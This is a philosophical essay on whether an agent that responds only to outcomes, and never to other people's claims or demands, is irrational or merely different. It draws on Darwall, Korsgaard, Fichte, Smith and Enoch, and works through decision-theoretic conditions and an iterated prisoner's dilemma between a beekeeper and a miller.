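These examples need not persuade a claim-blind agent. It doesn't share our conviction about the neighbor, so it doesn't need a theory that justifies it. It may wonder why we hold that conviction, but it can look for the answer in our upbringing or our feelings. If preferences are a bad guide to welfare, it will advise economists to stop using them. The examples should carry weight with people who already feel that the neighbor and the voters are entitled to something, and who have been trying to explain this by outcomes alone.

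### An illusion added to the view?

Darwall calls our view more comprehensive than that of an agent who never makes or heeds claims. If this means only that our view includes everything in the agent's view and more, then an astrologer's view is also more comprehensive than an astronomer's. He can follow her calculations, and he also believes in planetary influences that she does not. Yet we don't conclude that she is missing something. If what our view adds must also be real, then Darwall cannot call it more comprehensive without assuming that claims are reasons, which the agent denies.

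Korsgaard notes that his wording recalls Thomas Nagel's idea, in *The View from Nowhere*, that we can test apparent reasons by moving to a more objective standpoint. A wider view might pass this test by explaining how things look from the narrower one, but both we and the agent can offer such an explanation. We can say that the agent sees only outcomes because it lacks second-personal competence. The agent can say that we see claims because creatures who resent being cheated, and who feel bound by their word, find it easier to cooperate.

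It is easier to show a color-blind man that he is missing something than to show this to an agent that never makes or heeds claims. The man's friends can sort red and green apples in separate rooms and arrive at the same piles, and an instrument that measures light will detect the same difference. People also agree a good deal about which demands are valid, but no instrument can check their judgments, and the agent can attribute their agreement to a shared culture, like the agreement among duelists about which insults called for a duel.

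Darwall can reply that the agent has no instrument for detecting value either. The naive reasoner trusts its desires to show it what is good, and a sceptic could call that an illusion as well. According to Lavin, Darwall argues along these lines in his eleventh chapter, where he sees no more reason to doubt second-personal reasons than to doubt reasons that come from the value of outcomes, because the leading theories of what reasons are can accommodate both. This is a fair challenge to an agent that is confident about outcomes and dismissive of claims, but it does not show that second-personal reasons exist, only that those theories allow for them.

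Lavin also finds claims puzzling in a way that outcomes are not, because heeding a claim means submitting to someone else's sense of what reasons there are, which is different from following the reasons themselves. He thinks we need an account of how such deference could be rational, and that Darwall's compatibility argument does not provide one.

Other philosophers accept some reasons while rejecting second-personal ones. Rowland, in *Moral Error Theory without Epistemic Error Theory*, argues that even if some reasons are irreducibly normative, none of them is second-personal. A moral error theorist, who thinks that moral judgments are systematically false, could then hold that evidence gives us reasons for belief. Lerm (2012), in *Second-personal reasons*, sees the value of an account like Darwall's but also concludes that there are no second-personal reasons. Rowland and Lerm presumably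 make promises and resent slights like everyone else, so they have taken up the standpoint from which Darwall says that "we" can validate these reasons. If they are wrong to reject them, it is not because they have never taken up that standpoint.

In a passage Pauer-Studer quotes, Darwall says that second-personal authority can exist only if free and rational agents can rationally accept it. One ground he gives for accepting it is their interest in not being subject to other people's arbitrary will. A claim-blind agent with plans of its own shares this interest, since it does not want anyone to seize its tools. But the interest only gives it a reason to want other people to hold back, and perhaps to encourage them to believe in claims. It does not show that either the agent or other people have authority over the other. Darwall himself denies that authority follows from facts about what would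 be desirable. He can use the interest to support an authority that people already recognize in one another, but not to bring the agent to recognize it.

The agent is no better placed to prove that claims are an illusion. Its main evidence is that it does not see them, but it would not see them even if they were real.

### Requests and standing reasons

The philosopher David Enoch thinks we can explain how one person gives another a reason without supposing that second-personal reasons are a special kind. In *Giving Practical Reasons* (2011), he imagines that he is writing a mediocre paper on a topic that does not interest you. You have no reason to read his draft. Then he asks you to read it, and now you do have a reason, which he seems to have created just by asking.

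*Second-personal Reason-giving* (Peter 2015) explains Enoch's account of how requests and orders give reasons. If I remind you that tomorrow is your grandmother's birthday, I only draw your attention to a reason you already had to call her. A pedestrian who steps into the road changes the situation and gives drivers a reason to stop, by *triggering* the reason they already had to stop if anyone stepped out. Enoch thinks requests and orders are a special case of triggering. If someone asks you to read a draft, the request triggers the reason you already had to read it if asked.

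The hyphens make the condition part of what you have reason to do, which philosophers call the *wide-scope* reading. On the *narrow-scope* reading, if he asks you, you have a reason to read the draft, which leaves open whether you had any relevant reason beforehand. Enoch accepts that the narrow-scope statement is true but thinks the wide-scope one explains why. He treats law similarly. The upshot in *On (Not) Explaining Law's Reason-Giving Power* (Bix 2012) is that a law gives people reasons by changing their circumstances, so that reasons they already had on certain conditions now apply.

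If Enoch is right, whether the claim-blind agent is missing anything depends on what the standing reasons are like. Perhaps you had a reason to help colleagues when they ask because such help usually does some good. The naive reasoner can see that reason as well as anyone and take the request as a sign that help would now be useful. Weltman's *What Makes Requests Normative?* defends an even simpler view, on which a request creates no reasons and only reveals information that bears on what to do. If the same were true of demands, and the information concerned only outcomes, the agent would be right to treat "get off my foot" purely as evidence, and those of us who treat it as more than that would be confused.

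But a reason can exist before anyone makes a claim and still not be about outcomes. There may be a standing reason to move your foot off someone else's if they tell you to, whatever good or harm would come of it. As Peter describes Enoch's account, you have this reason whether or not you are aware of it or believe in it. An agent that responds only to outcomes would then be overlooking a reason it has, which would answer Korsgaard's question in Darwall's favor. Enoch's proposal might even strengthen the charge of blindness, because on his account the reason does not depend on the hearer's competence to accept anyone's authority.

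Peter defends second-personal reasons against Enoch, but her defense weakens the charge that the agent overlooks reasons it has. She grants that he can explain the request to read a draft, and perhaps even the case of the trodden foot. She then imagines an ill colleague whose career depends on a paper and who asks you to finish it for her. Neither of you knows whether there is a standing reason to help when someone in her position asks. Enoch can say only that you have a reason if there is a standing one and not otherwise. Peter thinks that if you both accept that your colleague has the authority to make this claim, and that you are accountable to her for meeting it, your agreement can itself give you a reason. She calls these reasons *constructed* and thinks they supplement the reasons that exist independently of us when we cannot tell what those are.

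Enoch could reply that people already have a reason to do what they have agreed to do, and that the agreement triggers it. But suppose Peter is right that the agreement creates the reason. A claim-blind agent never accepts anyone's authority, so it could not enter into this kind of agreement. If the sick colleague asked it to finish her paper, it would acquire no constructed reason to do so. It would therefore not be overlooking such a reason, just as the woman who never joined the choir does not overlook a reason to go to rehearsal.

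## Does governing oneself already require answering to others?

Darwall has trouble showing that the claim-blind agent overlooks reasons of its own, because he allows that it may never take up the second-person standpoint. Korsgaard thinks nobody can avoid that standpoint, since anyone who reflects on what to do is already giving herself orders and answering to herself for carrying them out. Fichte held that we become aware of our freedom only when someone else calls on us to use it. Michael Smith, in *Are There Reasons to Act Morally?* (2018), argued that a perfectly rational agent would have to care about leaving other people free. All three try to derive how an agent must regard others from what an agent is. If one of these arguments succeeds, a claim-blind agent falls short of a standard it cannot reject, because the standard comes from being an agent.

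### Orders to oneself

Korsgaard begins with self-consciousness. A cat that wants the fish on the table simply goes for it. A woman who notices that she is reaching for the fish because she is hungry can ask whether her hunger is a good reason to take it. If she decides it is, she adopts the principle of acting on it, and if not, she tells herself to leave the fish alone. On Korsgaard's view, she makes a law for herself either way and has to answer to herself if she breaks it, so she has a "second person within" before anyone else has spoken to her.

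Korsgaard thinks this explains how we know that we govern ourselves, and that Darwall cannot explain it. Darwall says we find out by making demands on one another and answering them. But then we might never have found out if resentment had been easier for us to avoid. It is also unclear how we could assume that the people we address govern themselves if we had no other way of knowing what that is like.

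Kant imagined a man whose prince will hang him unless he gives false evidence against someone honorable. The man may not know whether he would refuse, but he has to admit that he could. Korsgaard thinks this means he could bring himself to refuse because he thinks he ought to, and he can know this without anyone holding him to account. An agent that cannot recognize claims could learn the same thing about itself. It might judge that the honorable man's ruin would be worse than its own death, and see that it could bring itself to refuse for that reason.

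It is less clear that the agent would be giving itself orders. It could ask whether its hunger is a reason to eat, as a forager asks whether a mushroom is edible. When the forager finds out, she gains a true belief without anyone commanding anything. If she then eats the wrong mushroom, she has been careless, but she has not disobeyed anyone. Korsgaard would reply that a mind that accepted the reasons it found in the world would be taking direction from outside itself, and she cannot see where such reasons would get their authority. Darwall answers that a good outcome warrants our wanting it. Korsgaard suspects that this only repeats that there is reason to bring the outcome about, though she allows that "undue theoretical tidiness" may make her want a single source for all authority.

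Suppose she is right that every self-conscious agent commands itself. She concedes that this shows only that "I owe it to myself to treat you in a certain way", not that I owe it to you. *Toward a Post-Kantian Constructivism* (Samuel, 2023) illustrates the difference with a man who promises himself to smile at strangers more. If he feels grouchy and walks past one without smiling, he has broken his promise, but he did not owe the stranger a smile.

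A promise to you also differs from a promise to myself in who can release me from it. If I promised you that I would return your ladder by Saturday, you can release me by telling me to keep it for another week. If I promised only myself, you can't release me, but I can release myself without asking you. So a claim-blind agent could order itself never to tread on anyone's feet, and reproach itself whenever it did, without recognizing any claim in your "get off".

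### Are reasons public?

Korsgaard noticed this gap long before she discussed Darwall. In a passage from *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) that Samuel quotes, she criticizes philosophers who try to derive morality from private self-interest. She says that even if consistency forced me to take account of what you value, I would have duties "with respect to you, about you", but I would not owe you anything. Her solution was to deny that reasons are private.

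Korsgaard modeled this on Wittgenstein's argument that there could be no language that only one person could understand. If someone calls your name in the street, you cannot hear it as mere noise. You can walk on, but you will then be ignoring the caller, which you were not doing before the call. She thinks other people's reasons get through to us in the same way. If I am tormenting you and you ask how I would like it if someone did that to me, I realize that I would not only dislike it but resent it, and would think my tormentor had a reason to stop. Since I am only one person among others, I have to admit that you are giving me the same reason.

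A claim-blind agent can accept much of Korsgaard's argument. It understands what your words mean and can follow your reasons for wanting it to get off your foot. It can also accept that your reasons are reasons for everyone, because outcome-based reasons are about as public as reasons can be. An agent that acts only on such reasons does not treat its own pain as special, so it has no private reasons for Korsgaard to rule out, but it still doesn't recognize claims.

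So the argument has to rely on resentment. If asked how it would like being tormented, the claim-blind agent will say that it would dislike it very much and would act to prevent it. But it would not resent the torment, because resentment involves holding someone to a demand. Korsgaard's question can remind people who resent things that others may resent the same things with equal right, but it doesn't create resentment in an agent that has none.

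Pauer-Studer doubts that the public nature of reasons would lead even ordinary egoists to respect others. Korsgaard thinks that to act at all I must value myself, and that because reasons are public, I must then value other people too. Even if she is right, I could still make it my principle to put my interests before theirs. Pauer-Studer expects publicity to lead me to make some concessions, but not to treat others as ends in themselves, and she finds it hard to see why my egoism should stop me from being an agent.

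Tarasenko-Struc, whom Samuel cites, thinks the problem is Korsgaard's starting point. He reads her as holding that we begin with authority over ourselves, and that other people can obligate us only because we grant them some of it. On this view, whatever I owe you may turn out to be something I owe myself that happens to concern you. Samuel does not claim to have shown that Korsgaard cannot escape this problem, but he suspects that no amount of reflection on oneself will lead to other people unless the account already includes them. He would therefore include them from the start, as Fichte did.

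### The summons

Fichte wanted to explain how anyone can be aware of herself as free. If I look for my freedom in something I have done, I find a finished act, as fixed as any other fact about the world. If I look for the choice that produced it, I find another finished thing, and so on without end. Fichte proposed that somebody calls on me to act and leaves it to me what to do. I then become aware of myself as someone who has yet to decide. Only a free being could call on me in this way, so in becoming aware of my own freedom I also recognize someone else's.

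Samuel describes Korsgaard's account of agency as running from the inside out and Fichte's as running from the outside in. Korsgaard thinks someone who is already an agent can hear another's call and find a reason in it, whereas Fichte thinks hearing the call is what makes her an agent.

The claim that agency requires a summons from others could be about what causes agency. Children learn to talk because people talk to them, but a castaway can go on talking for years with nobody there. Similarly, a summons might start agency without being part of it. Fichte likened the summons to upbringing and wondered who could have brought up the first human couple. He answered that a spirit looked after them, as in Genesis. If agency needs a first tutor, it seems to need one as a cause.

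An agent that came about in some other way might then not need a summons. *Nature, agency, and the nature of agency* (Walden, 2018) discusses the philosopher Elijah Millgram's imagined creatures, the Piltdown Men. Each one is born, works out what sort of environment he is in, loads a suitable program from a stock of strategies, and runs it until he dies. He may herd yaks in the mountains or fish on the coast, without anyone having to call on him to act.

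Fichte could object that a Piltdown Man is not free, since he is only an animal with an unusually large stock of instincts and never asks whether to go on herding yaks. But we can imagine one who does ask. He compares what would happen if he stayed with the herd and if he moved to the coast, and he knows that the outcome depends on him. He has become aware of himself as someone who has yet to decide, and he did so by planning, not by listening to anybody. A follower of Fichte may say that this is still not awareness of freedom, but she would have to say what is missing. If she answers that no free being has recognized him, she is assuming what she set out to prove.

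Samuel prefers the view that being an agent consists in standing in relations of mutual recognition with other agents. On this view, a Piltdown Man who had never stood in such relations would not be an agent, however well he planned. This would close the gap in Korsgaard's argument, because answering to others would no longer have to follow from answering to oneself. But Samuel recommends the view largely for what it would explain, including how one person can owe something to another. A claim-blind agent does not believe that anyone owes anyone anything, so it would see nothing for the view to explain. Samuel also doubts that a definite set of moral requirements can be derived from the bare idea of recognition. He thinks it more promising to look at how recognition develops in actual forms of social life, but a claim-blind agent takes part in these only as an outsider.

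It is also doubtful that Fichte's summons requires much of the person who hears it. Pauer-Studer points out that Darwall takes it from Fichte's philosophy of law, whose main principle is that I must limit my freedom so that others can be free too. This principle concerns outward conduct. Kant, who also separated law from ethics in this way, thought that people could comply with the law whatever their motives. An agent that kept off its neighbors' land because trespassing is expensive would comply in full. Fichte's ethics, according to Pauer-Studer, starts instead from the self-determination of a single thinking subject.

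### Smith's ideal agent

Smith takes a rational agent to have two capacities, one for finding out what the world is like and one for getting what it wants. An ideal agent would have both to the greatest possible degree, whatever the world was like and whatever it wanted. Smith's argument does not require anyone to command or summon anyone else.

Such an agent might want to believe that grass is red. If grass is green, the agent cannot satisfy this desire and also know what color grass is. Smith concludes that an ideal agent must have a stronger desire not to interfere with its own knowledge. By similar reasoning, it must also want to maintain its capacities and not to spoil its later self's chances of getting what it wants.

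Smith then notices that I am exposed to my neighbors much as my later self is exposed to me. If they merely happen to leave me alone, I can think and act freely only by luck. I would be more secure if they were ideal agents too, and wanted to help every agent and interfere with none. Even when they felt like interfering, they would know what their ideal selves would want and could make themselves act accordingly. Smith concludes that every ideal agent wants to help all agents exercise their rational capacities and not to interfere. He thinks reason therefore supports a liberal morality, with basic education and healthcare for everyone.

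The step from oneself to others is hard to accept. A tenant is safer if everyone else in the building locks the front door, whether or not he locks it himself. Likewise, my security depends on my neighbors' goodwill towards me, not on mine towards them. Smith can reply that if I can be ideal only when my neighbors are, then whatever is true of ideal neighbors must be true of me. But this counts an agent as ideal partly for the security it gives others, when the original idea was that an ideal agent is secure in its own capacities. An agent strong enough to fend off everyone else might be secure without anybody's goodwill.

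Baiasu (2016), in *Constitutivism and Transcendental Practical Philosophy*, raises a more general doubt, quoting Eric Wiland's remark that extracting reasons from agency is like pulling rabbits out of hats. In other work, Smith says that some of the links in his argument are analytic. On Kant's definition, this means that they only spell out what a concept already contains, as "all bodies are extended" does for the concept of a body. But then either the desire to help others was already in the idea of an ideal agent, or it came from somewhere else.

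Even if Smith's argument succeeds, his ideal agent would behave very well but could still be claim-blind. Smith distinguishes not interfering from minimizing total interference. An agent that wanted only to minimize the total would interfere with its later self today if that prevented more interference tomorrow, but an ideal agent leaves the matter to its later self. If the same holds between people, an ideal agent will not interfere with A merely so that someone else will leave C alone. Darwall reaches the same verdict, but on the ground that A has a claim. Smith's agent leaves A alone because of a desire it must have to be ideal. If it did interfere, it would fall short of the ideal and A would be worse off, but nothing in the argument shows that A would have the authority to complain.

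Smith's account of blame leaves room for this. He says blame could be a reprimand or a requirement to pay compensation, but it might also be just keeping track of violations, so as to act if they form a pattern. A claim-blind agent can track violations the way it tracks which bridges flood.

The agent's reasons would also differ from ours in small matters. If it stood on your steel toecap, it would have a reason to move, because staying would thwart your desire for it to get off. But the strength of that reason would vary with how much you minded, while your authority over your foot would not.

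### A bad house or no house

In *Self-Constitution* (2009), Korsgaard compares acting with building a house. A house is for shelter, so one with a leaking roof is a bad house, and we don't need a further rule that houses should keep out the rain to judge it so. She thinks action also has a function, which is to unify the agent so that it can be the author of what it does, and that action is bad as action when it does this badly.

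Comparing agents to houses raises a difficulty for anyone who wants to call the claim-blind agent defective. A house with a leaking roof is a bad house, but an open field isn't, because it isn't a house at all. If nothing can be an agent without recognizing claims, then the claim-blind thing isn't an agent, so it can't be a defective one. If something can be an agent without recognizing claims, then it may be like a windowless barn, which isn't a bad house because nobody meant it to be lived in. We would then need to know why such an agent should recognize claims.

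Denying that such a being is an agent achieves very little, because it will go on planning, trading and predicting what people will do whatever we call it. There may also be no fact about agency that settles the matter. Walden argues that agency is like art, in that disputes about what counts as an instance of it are part of what it is. On this view, someone who says the being is not an agent is taking a side in the dispute without settling it, like a critic who says that a urinal is not art.

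Korsgaard would do better to say that an agent that cannot recognize claims is like a leaky house. It acts, but it does badly at making itself into a whole. We should then be able to find some way in which the agent is at odds with itself. A tyrant who trusts nobody and cannot control his temper might be divided in this way, but it is not obvious that his blindness to other people's claims is what divides him. An agent could ignore everyone's authority and still pursue its ends single-mindedly.

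In *Forms of Rational Agency*, Lavin distinguishes standards that apply to a thing because of what it is from standards that people impose on it. A vet judges a dog by what is healthy for dogs, while judges at a dog show use standards that breeders chose. A claim-blind agent could say that we criticize it by a standard we have imposed. To answer that the standard applies to the agent because of what it is, we would have to know what kind of thing the agent is.

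Constitutivists disagree about this. Schafer (2019), in *Kant*, explains that those who follow Aristotle derive norms from human nature. Others derive them from a minimal sort of rationality, from agency, or from the capacity of reason, which is how Schafer prefers to put it on Kant's behalf. The verdict is clearest on the Aristotelian version, where a human who could not recognize claims would be defective in roughly the way a deaf dog is, even if he got along quite well. This verdict depends on his being human, so it would not apply to an agent of some other kind.

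*Agency as Normative Kind* (2025) argues that every version of constitutivism is fundamentally Aristotelian. On its account, anyone who bases moral demands on what it is to be an agent treats agents as a kind with a built-in aim and measures them by how well they achieve it. That makes the choice of kind and aim more important, but the paper leaves open which constitutivist has identified the aim correctly. An agent that cannot recognize claims clearly has aims and often achieves them. To show that it is irrational, a constitutivist would have to show that recognizing claims is part of the aim of every agent, not just of agents like us.

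Fix (2026), in *Exceptional Exercises of Constitutive Capacities*, helps constitutivists a little. He thinks that a statement about the nature of our action can be true even though people sometimes act in ways that seem to refute it, and that its truth explains why those cases are odd. He applies this to the ideas that we act for the sake of something that seems good and that we know what we are doing when we act. One could try extending it to claims. A man mad with grief might ignore his neighbor's protests, and this would be an odd exercise of a capacity that normally includes heeding them.

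But the claim-blind agent never heeds protests, so ignoring them doesn't depart from its normal practice. We could call its conduct exceptional only if we first assigned the agent to a kind whose other members recognize claims.

An agent's strangeness is poor evidence that it is defective. Paakkunainen (2026), in *Disability and Nature-First Constitutivism*, argues that negative assumptions about disability distort our ideas of which capacities a good agent needs. Her main example is ADHD. She thinks we should take seriously the possibility that some disabled ways of being an agent are compatible with being an excellent one, and she connects this with the idea that agency comes in several forms. It does not follow that claim-blindness is one of these forms. People with ADHD can recognize claims, and someone with ADHD who forgets an appointment may be very sorry for having let her friend down.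 But a constitutivist who accepts Paakkunainen's warning will have to explain what the claim-blind agent fails to do, not just how it differs from us.

### Why be an agent?

In *Agency, shmagency*, Enoch (2006) asked why anyone should care about the standards of agency, even if there are some. If Korsgaard told the claim-blind thing that it is not really acting, because real action involves respect for persons, it could reply that it is happy to be a *shmagent*, which is as much like an agent as possible but lacks whatever feature the norms come from. The rules of chess give you a reason to aim at checkmate only if you have a reason to play chess. Similarly, the rules of agency would matter only if you had an independent reason to be an agent. In *Shmagency Revisited*, Enoch adds that a standard we cannot escape because we are agents may be just as arbitrary as a desire we happen to have.

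Constitutivists usually answer that you cannot stop being an agent the way you can stop playing chess. Korsgaard writes that human beings are "condemned to choice and action". If you resolve to stand still and do nothing, you have chosen to do that. You may faint, but you can't faint on purpose, because you would only be pretending. Walden explains that questions about how to live come up only for someone who is already deliberating, so anyone who asks for a reason to be an agent is acting as one.

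This is a good answer to someone who wants to give up choosing, but the claim-blind agent already makes choices and doesn't want to stop. Walden reports that critics accuse constitutivists of switching between two ideas of agency, a very general one that nobody can escape and a richer one that produces the norms. The accusation seems fair here, because the inescapable part is having to choose, and an agent can do that without recognizing anyone's authority.

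Leffler (2019), in *New Shmagency Worries*, finds a further weakness in the usual answer. He agrees that an agent who tried to turn itself into a shmagent would defeat itself. But there could also be shmagents who consider, from outside, whether to become agents. If agency requires recognizing claims, the claim-blind agent is in this position, because it never opted out of agency. If someone offered it a pill that would make it see claims as reasons, it would ask what difference the pill would make to the world. It might take the pill because people would trust it more. Or it might refuse, without defeating itself, because the pill would make it repay rich creditors with money that could do more good elsewhere.

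Some philosophers think constitutivists should not have tried to answer Enoch's shmagency objection by pointing out that agency is inescapable. In *The Shmagency Question*, Silverstein (2015) argues that philosophers have overestimated the objection because both sides misunderstand where agency's standard gets its authority. Paakkunainen argued in the earlier *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* that agency could give agents reasons even if nobody had a reason to be an agent. In the same way, a parent has a reason to get up when her baby cries, whether or not she ever had a reason to have a baby. If this is right, people who recognize claims need not justify being that sort of creature before paying their debts. But a man without a baby is not neglecting one, and Paakkunainen's defense seems to leave an agent that cannot recognize claims in his position.

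*How to be an epistemic constitutivist* distinguishes having no good reason to obey a norm from not being subject to it. A driver in France who thinks the speed limit is silly is still subject to it, even if he is right that he has no good reason to obey, whereas a driver in Spain is not subject to it at all. The paper calls the second kind of escape *jurisdictional* and takes the possibility of it to be a hallmark of constitutive norms. If a norm applies to me only because of what I am, it does not apply to something different. Constitutivism might then explain why claims bind everyone who can recognize them, but it would be a strange way to show that they bind an agent that cannot recognize them.

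Schafer argues that, in Kant's considered view, we know what practical reason is through our awareness of the moral law. On this reading, Kant never meant to answer the sceptic by deriving the moral law from a thinner idea of agency. Enoch's objection does not apply to this more modest project. But Kant then has nothing to say to an agent that is unaware of the moral law, except that it lacks the awareness he starts from.

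People who think the claim-blind agent is merely different should be careful about relying on Enoch's objection. Leffler (2024), in *Rationality, Shmationality*, turns the same objection against theories that base the norms of consistency on the nature of agency. A creature that never took the means to its ends could say that it was content to be *shmational*. If that reply is enough to dismiss claims, it is also enough to dismiss consistency, and the claim-blind agent can no longer cite its consistent beliefs and plans as proof that it reasons well.

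## Can an agent that sees no claims be fully coherent?

People who think the claim-blind agent is merely different usually point to its consistency. They can say that if its beliefs, preferences and plans fit together, our only complaint is that it isn't like us. Decision theory gives exact conditions for preferences to be consistent, so we can check whether an agent has to recognize claims to meet them.

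### Four conditions on preference

Suppose an agent is choosing what to plant on some land. Its options include gambles, because some of its plans might fail. The standard theory requires four things of its preferences:

- *Completeness*: given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- *Transitivity*: if it prefers apples to pears and pears to plums, it prefers apples to plums.
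- *Independence*: if it prefers apples to pears, it also prefers a coin toss between apples and plums to a coin toss between pears and plums. The plums are equally likely either way, so they should make no difference.
- *Continuity*: if it ranks apples above pears and pears above plums, then some gamble between apples and plums is exactly as good to it as pears for certain.

Breaking these conditions can cost an agent money. An agent that preferred apples to pears, pears to plums and plums to apples would pay a little each time to swap plums for pears, then pears for apples, then apples for plums. It would end up with the plums it started with and less money.

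John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that an agent that meets all four conditions chooses as if it had given every outcome a score and then picked the option with the highest average score, weighted by probability. Conversely, any agent that chooses this way meets all four conditions.

The conditions restrict only the pattern of an agent's preferences, not what it prefers, so they mention neither claims nor welfare. The requirements of consistency in belief and intention are similar. A consistent agent doesn't believe contradictions, plan to be in two places at once, or refuse to take the means it thinks its ends require. An agent can meet all these requirements while believing that no demand ever gives anyone a reason. That belief may be false, but it need not contradict anything else the agent thinks.

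### One interference or two

In Darwall's case, you can interfere with A's choices and thereby shock B out of interfering with C, so one interference will occur whatever you do. Suppose that seeing you interfere would also shock D out of interfering with E. You can now either interfere once yourself or let B and D each interfere.

A claim-blind agent that thinks all interferences equally bad will interfere with A if doing so prevents two other interferences. A woman who honors A's claim will leave A alone. We can represent both with scores. The agent subtracts one point for each interference, whoever commits it. The woman does the same, but subtracts ten more for each interference she commits herself.

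| | Interferences in total | The agent's score | The woman's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interfere with A | 1 | −1 | −11 |
| Leave A alone | 2 | −2 | −2 |

The scores also determine what each of them does under risk. If the shock might fail to stop B and D, the agent will interfere only if the shock is more likely than not to work, while the woman will leave A alone however likely it is to work. Both choose by average score, so both meet all four conditions.

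The woman would interfere with A to stop more than eleven other interferences. This is consistent with Darwall's view, since he allows that a requirement not to interfere may have some weight without always winning. Someone who would never interfere, whatever the numbers, breaks the continuity condition, because no benefit could make up for even a tiny chance that she would interfere with somebody. No finite score for interfering is low enough to represent her preferences. A man who felt like that about treading on feet could hardly walk down a busy street. But an agent that sees no claims can break the condition too, for instance by holding that no number of pleasant afternoons could make up for one death.

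Philosophers sometimes call this way of turning a duty into a ranking *consequentializing*. It works only if the description of an outcome includes who did what, and only if each person has their own ranking. If B also came to honor claims, he would put his own interference with C at the bottom of his ranking, just as the woman puts her interference with A at the bottom of hers. They could then rank the same two outcomes in opposite orders without either being inconsistent.

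The woman's ranking may also have to change over time. If she takes off ten extra points for every interference she will ever commit, she will interfere with A today to stop herself from committing two interferences tomorrow, which fails to honor A's claim. She can avoid this by taking off the extra points only for what she is doing now. But then she will hope today that she interferes with somebody tomorrow if that would stop two other people from interfering, and tomorrow she will refuse to do it. The four conditions allow this change because they apply only to preferences at a single time. Still, the claim-blind agent's ranking stays the same from day to day, so if either agent looks unstable, it is the woman.

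Darwall could say that the scores match the woman's choice but reverse the order of her desire and her reason. He quotes the philosopher John Dewey, who thought that what satisfies desire and what comes to us as a demand have different origins, and that neither reduces to the other. On Darwall's view, A's claim is first of all a reason to do as A demands. The woman already has that reason, which is why she wants the outcome in which she leaves A alone.

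But preferences alone don't show which reason came first. The scrupulous man who avoids stepping on other people's feet, but doesn't see himself as accountable to anyone for it, might have a similar rule about interference and exactly the same scores as the woman, even though he is claim-blind and she isn't. Both would pass a test of coherent preferences, so the test couldn't distinguish them.

### Honey and flour

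An agent can also imitate respect for claims without having a rule about it, if it deals with the same people often enough. Suppose a claim-blind agent keeps bees and swaps honey for a miller's flour once a month. Either can cheat, by adding syrup to the honey or chalk to the flour. The table gives the agent's payoff first and then the miller's, in units of whatever each wants.

| | The miller is honest | The miller cheats |
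|---|---|---|
| The agent is honest | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| The agent cheats | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If they trade only once, the agent does better by cheating, whatever the miller does, since 5 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. The same is true for the miller. But if both cheat, they get 1 each instead of the 3 each they would have got if neither had cheated. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*.

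Now suppose that after each swap there is a chance *p* that they will trade again the next month. The miller is honest until the agent cheats him, and after that he cheats forever. If the agent is always honest, it can expect a total of

3 + 3*p* + 3*p*² + … = 3/(1 − *p*).

If it cheats straight away, it gets 5 once and then 1 in every later month, because its best reply to a miller who always cheats is to cheat as well. Its expected total is

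5 + *p* + *p*² + … = 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*).

Honesty does at least as well when 3/(1 − *p*) is no less than 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*). Multiplying both sides by 1 − *p* gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4*p*, and so

*p* ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

By cheating, the agent gains 2 units now but loses 2 units in each later month, so it does better by being honest if it can expect more than one later month on average. With a nine in ten chance of another swap each month, honesty yields an expected 30 units and cheating 14. Putting off cheating would not help, because the agent faces the same comparison every month.

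If the chance of another swap is below 0.5, the agent thins the honey at once. At 0.4, honesty is worth 5 units and cheating about 5.7. The agent will also cheat if it knows that the miller is retiring and that this is their last swap. If the miller is claim-blind too, a known last date leads both of them to cheat from the first month. Neither has a reason to be honest in the final month, so cheating in the month before can't make the final month any worse for them, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier month.

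The agent's honesty also depends on how often the miller notices thinned honey. The agent stays honest only if the chance of detection is at least (1 − *p*)/*p*, where *p* is the chance of another swap. If *p* is nine-tenths, the minimum is one in nine, so even a rather careless miller is safe. But if he can't taste the syrup at all, the agent will cheat him every month they trade.

The agent need not be selfish, since it may be selling bread made from the flour to pay for a hospital. An agent that cared equally about the miller's payoff and its own would face no dilemma, because honesty towards an honest miller gives them 6 units in total and cheating him gives them 5. It would send good honey even in the last month, but it would still thin the honey with syrup if that saved enough money to do more good elsewhere.

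Someone who recognizes the miller's claim may also cheat him, but she still thinks he is entitled to good honey in the last month as much as in the first, whether or not he can taste the difference. If he catches her, she owes him an apology and a refund. The agent would pay the refund if that persuaded him to trade again, but would see no point in it if he had already sold the mill.

### Tuesdays

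Philosophers have used much stranger characters than the beekeeper to test whether coherence is all that reason requires. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the usual way, except that he is indifferent to any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. He would rather have an agonizing operation on a Tuesday than a much milder one on a Wednesday. He knows how much the operation will hurt and that he will be the one in pain. Parfit thought the man was irrational, because the day of the week is no reason to prefer the worse pain.

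The philosopher Sharon Street defended the man. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) explains that she distinguished two versions of the story. In one, the man starts to care about Tuesday's pain when Tuesday begins, so he works against himself, booking the operation beforehand and trying to cancel it when the day arrives. In the other, he doesn't mind the pain even on Tuesdays. Street calls this second man Indy and imagines that evolution gave him a weekly spell of detachment, so that he bears pain on Tuesdays like a monk walking over hot coals. Once we picture him in detail, booking his operations for Tuesdays seems quite sensible.

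*Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* replies that Indy doesn't prefer Tuesdays as such. If he were locked in a dungeon, he could tell it was Tuesday because he had stopped minding the pain. We could test him by offering a choice between moderate suffering on Wednesday and intense suffering on Tuesday, when a machine would make him feel exactly as he would on any other day. If he chooses Wednesday, he was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. If he chooses Tuesday, he seems as irrational as Parfit said.

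Even if the man who chooses Tuesday is irrational despite being consistent, it doesn't follow that the claim-blind agent is irrational too. The man cares about his own suffering but makes an exception for one day of the week, whereas the agent has never cared about claims and so makes no exception.

The agent might even turn Parfit's complaint about arbitrary distinctions against us. The woman who leaves A alone thinks interference is bad whoever commits it, yet she lets two interferences happen to avoid committing one. The agent could ask why it should matter who interferes, any more than it matters what day it is. She can answer that A is entitled to demand that she keep out of his affairs, and that days of the week have no such entitlement. Most people would accept this answer, but it relies on a claim, which is the kind of reason the agent doesn't see.

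### A coherent Caligula

In *Morality as consistency in living*, Gibbard (1999) made the emperor Caligula the best-known example of a consistent monster. Gibbard's Caligula tortures people for fun, knows all the relevant facts, and has values that fit together perfectly. Street calls such characters *ideally coherent eccentrics*. Another is a person who cares above all about counting blades of grass.

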